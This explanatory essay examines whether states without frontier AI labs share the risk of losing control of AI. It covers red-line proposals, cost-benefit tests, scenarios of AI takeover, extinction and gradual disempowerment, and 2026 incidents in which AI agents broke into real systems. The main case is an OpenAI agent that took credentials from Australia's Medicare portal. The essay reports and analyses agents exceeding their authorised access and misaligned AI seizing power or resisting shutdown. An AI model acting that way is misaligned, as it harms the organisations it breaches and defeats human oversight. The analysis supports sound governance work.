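# Do states without frontier AI labs share the risk of losing control of AI?

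## What does it mean to say that all states share the risk of losing control of AI?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. It can range from a single incident to a permanent, worldwide condition. Scientists, former heads of state and United Nations officials have called for international rules to prevent it. Supporters of such rules argue that every country has an interest in them because every country would suffer from loss of control. Only the United States and, some months behind, China have companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. Every other country, from Australia to the least developed states, is a latecomer. A latecomer could share the danger with the United States and China but lack their reasons for accepting rules to prevent it.

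In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, asked the UN Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). That month Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international limits (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework for managing their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted countries to develop such a framework within a year so that humanity keeps control of the technology (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

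### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can arise because developers train models instead of writing out their behaviour, and cannot fully predict what the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may set a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no more accurate. Second, a model may draw a wrong general lesson from its training data. A misaligned model might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal.

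The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions for the severe loss-of-control scenarios: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Misalignment alone is therefore not loss of control. It is also not the only possible source of the tendency, since a person could direct a system to escape control. Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are because they disagree about future capabilities, behaviour and deployment. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

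Definitions of loss of control also differ, and the choice of definition affects whether the risk is shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that wording, a single company's failure to reliably control one model could qualify.

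Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition in the literature. They placed twelve published scenarios on two scales, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and derived three degrees:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
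- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Only the strict degree affects every state by definition. The victims of a bounded event depend on where the system runs and what it can reach, so whether all states share that risk is an empirical question. Stix and colleagues took the boundary between the lower two degrees from the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event, but damage below that threshold could still ruin a small economy.

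The word "control" is also ambiguous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to shape the world in desired ways, and argues that people could lose that ability through sufficient disruption by AI even if no AI gained it. Most states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). These states have little control over frontier models to lose, but they could lose control over their own affairs through a failure in somebody else's system.

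### What a red line would prohibit

An AI red line is an internationally agreed prohibition on an AI use or behaviour judged too dangerous to allow. The best-known campaign for such prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

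Some red lines restrict what people do with AI, such as a ban on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others restrict what a system itself can do, whatever its user asks. Most proposals on loss of control take this second form, including limits on self-replication. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and ...". The prohibition covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. It is meant to prevent a model from installing copies of itself on computers its operators do not manage, because switching off the original would then no longer stop it.

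To enforce the line, IDAIS proposes that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or computing power. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross it. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, argues that self-replication suits this approach because copying involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking", which IDAIS would also prohibit, is harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether a model that gathers extra computing power for a user's harmless task would count. According to the essay, developers of current language models probably could not prove compliance even with a well-defined line.

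The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives a related example, the termination principle, which would forbid developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control over it. The campaign does not endorse a particular list of red lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

The World Economic Forum (2025) lists universality as a desirable property of a red line, meaning it should apply consistently across countries. A ban on AI self-replication would then apply to Kenya and the United States on the same terms, although the companies most likely to break it are in the frontier powers.

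### The objection and the reply

Critics object that a rule worded the same for all states can affect them unequally, because stopping dangerous development now would leave the leading powers ahead and make it harder for others to catch up. The IDAIS statement lends this objection some support. It would make access to global markets conditional on national rules that pass an international audit, and would limit the spread of the most dangerous technologies, though it promises broad access to the benefits. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, add that adopting costly compliance measures early may reduce innovation in states with little capacity.

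Supporters reply that everyone has a stake in avoiding loss of control, whoever leads the industry. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that even rival governments "share a common interest in avoiding disasters that would transcend their borders". The campaign offers this as evidence that agreement is feasible between governments divided by economic or geopolitical rivalry. The United States and China fit that description well, since both have frontier companies to restrain and each can fear what the other's might build. A state with no such company is in a different position, and applying the statement to it takes further argument. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that countries in that position should be concerned.

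### Who the latecomers are

According to the UN panel's report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. Those other countries have little else in common, so it helps to sort them into three tiers.

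The first consists of rich states without a frontier lab, such as Australia. They can pay for AI services and have established regulators, but the United Nations panel found that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier systems.

Middle powers have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to influence other states, but not enough to lead in AI. Examples include India and Brazil. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also belong here, and they have capital to invest in computing. This tier overlaps with the first, since a rich state may also have diplomatic weight.

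States with little computing power make up the third tier, which includes most members of the African Union and the small island states of the Pacific and Caribbean. Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centres in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. Such counts are a crude measure (the same source lists fewer in China than in Germany), but internet use is also unequal. About 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income ones.

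"Latecomer" and "Global South", the usual collective name for developing countries, cover different groups of states. Germany and Japan are latecomers in frontier AI but are not considered part of the Global South. Cai and Guan include Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in the Global South, but acknowledge that these high-income states fit the label awkwardly. China is a frontier power, although its leaders describe it as part of the Global South.

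Developing countries do not form a bloc on AI either. Cai and Guan divide them into four types by their capabilities and priorities, and expect only loose cooperation among them on particular issues, such as affordable computing power. They argue that many of these governments care less about catastrophic risks from frontier models than about early warnings for farmers, public health, access to education and digital identity. A government can have these priorities without denying that a catastrophe would affect it.

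### From shared exposure to shared interest

The reply to the critics therefore takes a step that is easy to miss, from a state's exposure to its interest. Exposure means the harm a state would suffer if control were lost, together with the chance that the harm reaches it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* takes this step when it argues that, faced with irreversible threats that cross borders, international cooperation is "the most rational form of national self-interest". It cites earlier treaties, from nuclear non-proliferation to the protection of the ozone layer, as evidence that such cooperation can work.

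The OECD-hosted essay supplies part of the missing argument. It argues that a patchwork of national rules would be ineffective because failures could cascade across borders. If so, a state that wants protection has to seek it through international rules. This leaves open how much protection a given agreement would provide and what a given state would have to give up for it.

A simple test brings these considerations together. A state is better off with an agreement than without one if

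(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of loss of control without the agreement, and p₁ is the probability with it. L is the loss the state would suffer, and C is what it gives up, such as AI benefits it forgoes or receives late. The test values a small chance of a large loss by multiplying the loss by its probability. Not every government would accept this, but the test shows which quantities matter.

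Wanting an agreement to exist is also different from having a reason to join it. If other states would go ahead anyway, a state can enjoy the lower risk without signing. It has reason to join only if its own joining lowers the probability further or brings other gains, and these have to outweigh the cost:

q × L + G > C

In this second test, q is how much the state's own joining lowers the probability. G is everything else that joining brings, including any side payment (money, technology or favourable terms given in return for membership).

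Consider two hypothetical states. Each would lose 100 units if humans lost control of AI, and an agreement would cut the probability of that from 10% to 6%. State A has plenty of doctors and teachers and would give up little under the agreement. State B has few doctors and teachers and had planned to use advanced AI to fill the gap.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if control is lost | 100 | 100 |
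| Expected benefit of the agreement (4% of 100) | 4 | 4 |
| What the state gives up | 1 | 7 |
| Net result | +3 | −3 |

The two states are equally exposed to a loss of control, but they have opposite interests in the agreement. Both governments could truthfully say that losing control of AI would be a disaster for their people, and on these numbers State B would still be right to oppose the agreement. State B would support it if the agreement lowered the probability of losing control below 3%, or if the other members paid State B more than 3 units.

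Joining is harder to justify, even for State A. Suppose that the agreement will go ahead regardless, that only members bear its costs, and that each of these two states would lower the probability by only 0.1 percentage points by joining. State A then gains 3.9 units by staying out and 3 by joining, so it should support the agreement but leave others to join it. State A would need a side payment of more than 0.9 units to join, and State B would need more than 6.9. But if the agreement would collapse without State A, the whole 4-point fall depends on its decision, and it should join without any payment.

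Frontier powers are closer to that last position. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants at a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025 saw coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control. The assumption that only members bear the burden also makes joining late look better than it is, because if a red line delayed an American model, customers in countries that never signed would wait for it too.

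Under the IDAIS proposal on market access, a state might have to adopt the red lines to keep its export markets. It might sign for that reason alone, even if it thought the danger was remote and its own influence negligible. Its signature would then be poor evidence that it saw a shared interest in preventing loss of control.

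## If control were lost worldwide, would any state be spared?

A state shares the danger of a worldwide loss of control only if the harm would reach it. Researchers describe four kinds of global catastrophe that advanced AI, or the race to build it, could cause: human extinction, permanent rule by AI systems, a gradual loss of human influence over economies and governments, and war between great powers. Extinction would spare nobody, but in the other three, a country's location, wealth and use of AI could affect how much harm it suffers.

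### Human extinction

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in every important field. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, whatever its goal. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system that is given the goal of making paperclips and converts the whole Earth into them. Such a system could wipe people out without any hostility towards them, because it would have a use for the land, energy and materials they depend on.

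In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three ways an AI takeover could kill people. The AI might kill people to seize or keep power. Its industrial growth might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and materials. It might also want to harm people because of preferences it picked up in training, though Greenblatt thinks this unlikely.

Distance and borders would not protect anyone from industrial growth on that scale, because even a remote island shares its ocean and atmosphere with the rest of the world. Its people would be exposed even if none of them used AI. An island can sometimes keep out a natural pandemic by closing its ports, but an AI trying to kill everyone could release a pathogen on the island itself.

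Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect this outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

### Survival under AI rule

Greenblatt disagrees. If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, Greenblatt would expect about half of the people alive at the time to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. These estimates are not higher mainly because keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for human survival might therefore be enough. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that an AI would have such a preference and that it would be enough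 to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Greenblatt stresses that these numbers are guesses. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10–15%.

If half of humanity survived, some countries could lose a larger share of their people than others, depending on how the AI took over. An AI that killed to secure its power would have most reason to attack states that could resist it, such as those with strong armed forces or labs able to build a rival AI. A small state with neither might escape attack. But if the AI used a pandemic, or if its takeover cut off trade in medicine and fuel, countries with few hospitals and unreliable electricity would probably suffer heavier losses.

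John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks such in-between outcomes are unlikely. He gives superintelligence a 29% chance of causing extinction or leaving only a tiny captive remnant, and a 63% chance of killing less than 1% of people, which leaves 8% for everything in between. These figures include futures in which no takeover happens. Levin argues that armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. An AI strong enough to kill half of humanity would also probably soon be strong enough to kill the rest.

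On this view, where people live would rarely decide whether they survive. But Levin's figures are for the whole world, and 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people, more than most countries have, so a disaster that counted as mild on this scale could still destroy a small state.

Thompson, an economist, gives a different reason for hope: even a selfish superintelligence might gain by leaving people something. In the basic model, an AI wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. It buys the zinc if humans can punish theft severely enough. Thompson then removes the power to punish and considers three situations:

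- **Several AIs rule different territories.** People can move between them, so an AI that takes too much loses the people who produce what it wants.
- **One AI rules everyone and expects to do so for a long time.** It takes only part of what people make, because taking everything would leave less to take later.
- **The AI has no lasting stake in human output.** People can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays them in advance.

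In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is too short-sighted to care about future output. How a population fared would then depend partly on where it lived. People who could reach a rival AI's territory, or who produced something an AI wanted, would do better than people who could do neither. But the argument assumes that human work is still useful to the AI. A superintelligence with its own mines and robots might have no use for human miners in Zambia or Australia.

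Even if a state's people survived, they would not govern themselves. Greenblatt notes that an AI might keep people alive in a shelter while it destroyed the environment outside. Even if the AI treated people better than that, no government could carry out a policy that the AI opposed. A small state might lose less power than the United States, but it would be no better able to regain it.

### Gradual disempowerment

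People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that governments serve their people partly because they need them. Citizens do the work and pay the taxes. They also staff the army, the police and the courts, and can refuse orders that they find intolerable. AI could remove each of these reasons in turn:

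1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so are cheaper and faster.
2. Wages shrink, so households have less influence as consumers and pay less tax.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, and have less reason to educate their people or keep them prosperous.
4. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons take over work that soldiers and police officers might have refused to do, and make protest easier to suppress.
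5. AI systems draft and interpret laws that citizens can no longer follow without AI's help.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Norway, a democracy with large oil revenues, shows that the result is not inevitable. But Norway still needs its people to work, and a fully automated economy might not.

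In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but lose their say over the economy and the state. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of process passive loss of control and distinguishes it from scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine oversight.

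Low use of AI would give more protection here than against a takeover, because a government that still depends on farmers, soldiers and clerks has to keep at least some of them on its side. According to the same report, adoption rates exceed 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but are below 10% in many poorer countries.

That protection may not last, because a government that kept people in charge of defence and economic planning could fall behind one that handed the work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. A country that imports grain and fuel would also have to match the prices that AI-run businesses elsewhere were willing to pay, even if it used no AI itself.

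Latecomers could also lose tax revenue that, unlike frontier powers, they might be unable to replace. In the sequence above, governments replace taxes on workers with taxes on AI profits, but those profits would arise mainly where the AI companies are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI could reduce the incentive to move service work to cheaper countries. A state that lost its call centres to an American company's AI would lose the workers' taxes and might never be able to tax the profits. Its government would still need its people but would have less money to spend on them.

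Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual outcome as "global and permanent". Their argument that it would be global depends on competition forcing every state down the same path, which is less certain than their claim that automation would weaken citizens in the states that adopt it most. For a country with little AI, the more immediate danger may be that it grows weaker relative to other countries.

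### War between great powers

The race for superintelligence could also end in war, before or without any loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several routes to a war between nuclear powers. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which makes it tempting to let AI control nuclear launches. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision, and automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

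AI also makes military strength harder to judge. Rivals can count missiles and aircraft, but they cannot easily measure what an AI system can do, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Each might also fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, for example by finding its nuclear submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might strike first.

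Automation could also weaken trade as a restraint on war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing. Countries then need less from one another, come to regard their trading partners as expendable, and prepare for war.

Distance would give some protection in this scenario. A state without nuclear weapons, far from the fighting, might escape attack, as much of South America probably would in a war between the United States and China. It would still suffer from the collapse of trade, and smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any target. A latecomer that hosted large data centres for one side might become a target.

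The risk of such a war gives distant states a reason to want the race slowed, but it is weaker evidence that they share the risk of losing control, because a war could break out while people still controlled every AI system involved. A red line against self-replicating AI would reduce the danger of war only if it also slowed the race or made the rivals less afraid of each other.

### The Vassal's Wager

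*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines what several of these dangers, taken together, mean for middle powers. It assumes that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and focuses on futures in which AI progresses quickly and takes over most AI research. Once it does, everything of strategic importance depends on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. A lead grows because better AI produces still better AI, and the leader can turn that lead into overwhelming military power.

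The United States and China then have strong reasons to race, and in the model the race can end in three ways. One country may win and permanently dominate the world. The country that expects to lose may attack while it still can, starting a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, resulting in human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

A middle power in this world can neither win the race nor force the others to stop. One option, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For this to work, the superpower must be first to build overwhelmingly capable AI, avoid a war, and keep control of the AI. It must then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty, which the ally would be unable to defend.

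Some invented numbers show how quickly the odds fall. Suppose the patron has a 60% chance of being first, then an 80% chance of avoiding war and an 80% chance of keeping control. Its overall chance of success is 38%. If there is a 70% chance that it would then respect its ally's sovereignty, the ally's chance is only 27%. Both run the same risk of losing control, but the ally also runs the risk that the patron won't respect its sovereignty.

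Governments already accept milder versions of this dependence. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), states may have to limit technological cooperation with China or make security commitments to keep their access to American AI, and the United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in a partnership with the United States. The partnership gives the Emirates a reason to hope that the United States stays ahead, though it falls far short of staking national survival on an American victory.

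The model's conclusions depend heavily on the claim that a single factor decides everything, which there are good reasons to doubt, at least for the next few years. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold critical positions in the supply chain for AI chips and could delay a superpower's programme by refusing to supply it. The paper acknowledges this but predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". Some middle powers also have nuclear weapons, but the paper argues that these are a poor deterrent here because it would be unclear when a state would use them, and using them would be a final step with no milder option available.

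There are also economic and physical reasons for doubt. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that most of what AI needs to be useful lies outside the United States, and that companies selling general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value they create. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to other countries. This would make middle powers richer and harder to ignore, provided they could still buy the best models. Rendall and colleagues report sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would slow the leader in turning better software into greater power.

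These objections weaken the prediction that one superpower would dominate everyone else, but they give much less reason to think that a middle power could protect itself if control were lost. An AI that could defeat the United States' efforts to stop it could probably defeat Portugal's too, whatever Portugal's share of the economic gains had been. The Netherlands could use its position in the supply chain to delay the race, but this would help only before control was lost. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a later paper by the same group, proposes that middle powers act together to stop that development.

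### How likely is a global catastrophe?

Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous". In February 2026, before the break-ins by AI agents later that year, it judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at levels that would allow a severe loss of control.

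In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Attendees of that event, a public discussion at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, but they had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

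A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median answers depended strongly on how fast AI improves:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
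| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Some forecasters gave lower figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The question is an imprecise measure of loss of control because it counts deaths from deliberate misuse and excludes a future in which AI takes power but kills few people. It also does not specify where the victims would live.

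Uncertainty about whether AI will cause human extinction applies equally to states with and without frontier labs, because extinction would be a single worldwide event. If the probability that it happens this century is 1%, it is 1% for both Kenya and the United States. Someone who thinks the danger is remote has a reason to give it less weight in both countries, but no reason to think that Kenya is safer.

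The possible gains are much less equal than the possible losses. A frontier power that won the race could gain military dominance and most of the AI industry's profits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study's estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to economic growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Suppose racing ahead has a 90% chance of success, worth 30 units to a frontier power and 8 to a latecomer, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which every state loses 100 units. On average, the frontier power would gain 17 units and the latecomer would lose 2.8.

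Given those numbers, the latecomer has the stronger reason to want the race stopped. That reason would weaken if cheap AI services spread most of the gains abroad, or if a poor country valued its small share more than a rich country valued a large one.

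## Do smaller failures of control fall harder on states without frontier labs?

In 2026, AI agents built by American companies entered computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching websites and running programs. These incidents were probably deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. They had identifiable victims, so they offer some evidence on who is harmed by a limited failure and what a state can do when the developer is abroad. The best-documented case happened in Australia, a rich state without a frontier lab.

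### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI staff asked an internal model to research how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It copied public and non-public files, took login credentials and left its own files on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in New York that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (*Press conference*, 2026).

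The direct effects were small. The portal holds totals on matters such as spending, and investigators found no sign that the agent had reached any individual's records. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of three other agencies that month. They downloaded survey totals from Victoria's health department, and system settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. They also tried to get past the access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but what they downloaded there appears to have been public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the Medicare breach as the first known case of an AI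 agent hacking a government website.

The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
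| 24 July | Australia's cyber agency comments on a different OpenAI break-in | 35 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the Medicare breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

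On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, published advice about OpenAI models that had accessed Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Australia did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its own government systems five weeks earlier. OpenAI found that breach only in August, when the Hugging Face case led it to review old training runs.

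OpenAI then waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. It sent the email to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia dealt with it. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later listed login credentials among the things it took.

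Australia was responsible for some of the delay, because the prime minister's office was not told until nine days after OpenAI's email. His department, PM&C, examined both failures in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which judged the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not suit an unintentional incident.

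Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to report it. OpenAI apologised. It admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It promised credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund and a taskforce of outside Australian experts to propose better rules for reporting such cases. Kwon travelled to Sydney to answer questions from parliament.

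Everything OpenAI offered was voluntary. The government asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. In November, a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article also reports that the government's plans for future incidents include an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, and possibly a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

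### The other incidents

Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own systems and reported it in mid-July. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had been responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The company had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. A week later it disclosed that the same episode had affected other services (Moon, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

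Three other American developers have reported similar cases, all during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta confirmed that one of its models broke into a company's systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini broke into the systems of three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

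| Incident | Developer's country | Victim's country | Notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | United States | Australia | 83 days after the breach | Apology, expert taskforce, security credits |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | United States | United States | Victim found it first; OpenAI confirmed its role about a week later | California's lawsuit, filed in November |
| Anthropic: four incidents | United States | Unclear | Public disclosure between 30 July and 9 September | Published assessment of the models' behaviour |
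| Meta: one company | United States | Unclear | Publicly confirmed by August | Unclear |
| Google: three companies | United States | Unclear | Publicly confirmed by September | Unclear |

The table shows that a state can suffer a failure of control even if it has no frontier lab, took no part in the test and had not installed the model. It does not show that such states suffer more often or more severely than the United States. The American victim, Hugging Face, learned of its break-in much sooner than the Australian one, Services Australia. But Hugging Face is a technology company that was watching its own systems, while Services Australia was running an old-fashioned statistics website, so the difference may be due more to the organisations than to their countries.

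The sample is also skewed in at least three ways. It includes only cases that developers looked for and published, and all of those developers are American. It leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed, which are probably more common where security is weak. It depends on what the developers were testing. The agent went to an Australian website because somebody had asked it about Victoria. Researchers ask more questions about countries that publish a lot of data in English, so those countries would receive more such visits even if their defences were good.

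OpenAI has better evidence than this table provides. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). If the four Australian agencies are among them, Australia accounts for up to 4% of the organisations but about 0.3% of the world's people. That would fit the idea that rich, heavily digitised countries attract more incidents, though four cases are far too few to support a firm conclusion. A breakdown of the full list by country would show whether poorer states are missing because agents rarely entered their systems or because OpenAI has not found the cases.

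### What makes a latecomer more exposed

States without frontier labs have less legal power over the developers. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a California court can order it to hand over documents, pay penalties or change how it tests its models. An Australian court could rule against the company, but might need American courts to enforce the ruling if OpenAI refused to comply.

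Australia could make up for some of this with commercial and diplomatic influence. Altman spoke to Albanese on the day of the announcement, and an executive flew in for the inquiry. The Rapid Review recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in Australia, partly because their presence would increase the government's leverage. A small, poor state has less to offer such a company or threaten it with, so it would probably struggle to get the same attention, let alone the same credits.

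A state without a frontier lab also depends on the developer to find out that anything happened. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach by searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs, which only it holds. By October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing such records, with about 7,000 dedicated chips. No government outside the United States could have ordered that search in June, because none knew there was anything to look for.

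Mandatory reporting would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. But an Australian reporting law would protect only Australia. If each state has to pass and enforce its own, those with small markets and few lawyers will probably wait longest for notice. This is an argument for an international duty to report incidents, which could exist without a ban on dangerous systems.

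Weak cyber defence makes it easier for an agent to break in and harder to repair the damage. The Australian National Audit Office warned in an earlier audit that agencies with low cyber resilience are more susceptible to attack and less likely to recover. After the Medicare breach, the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

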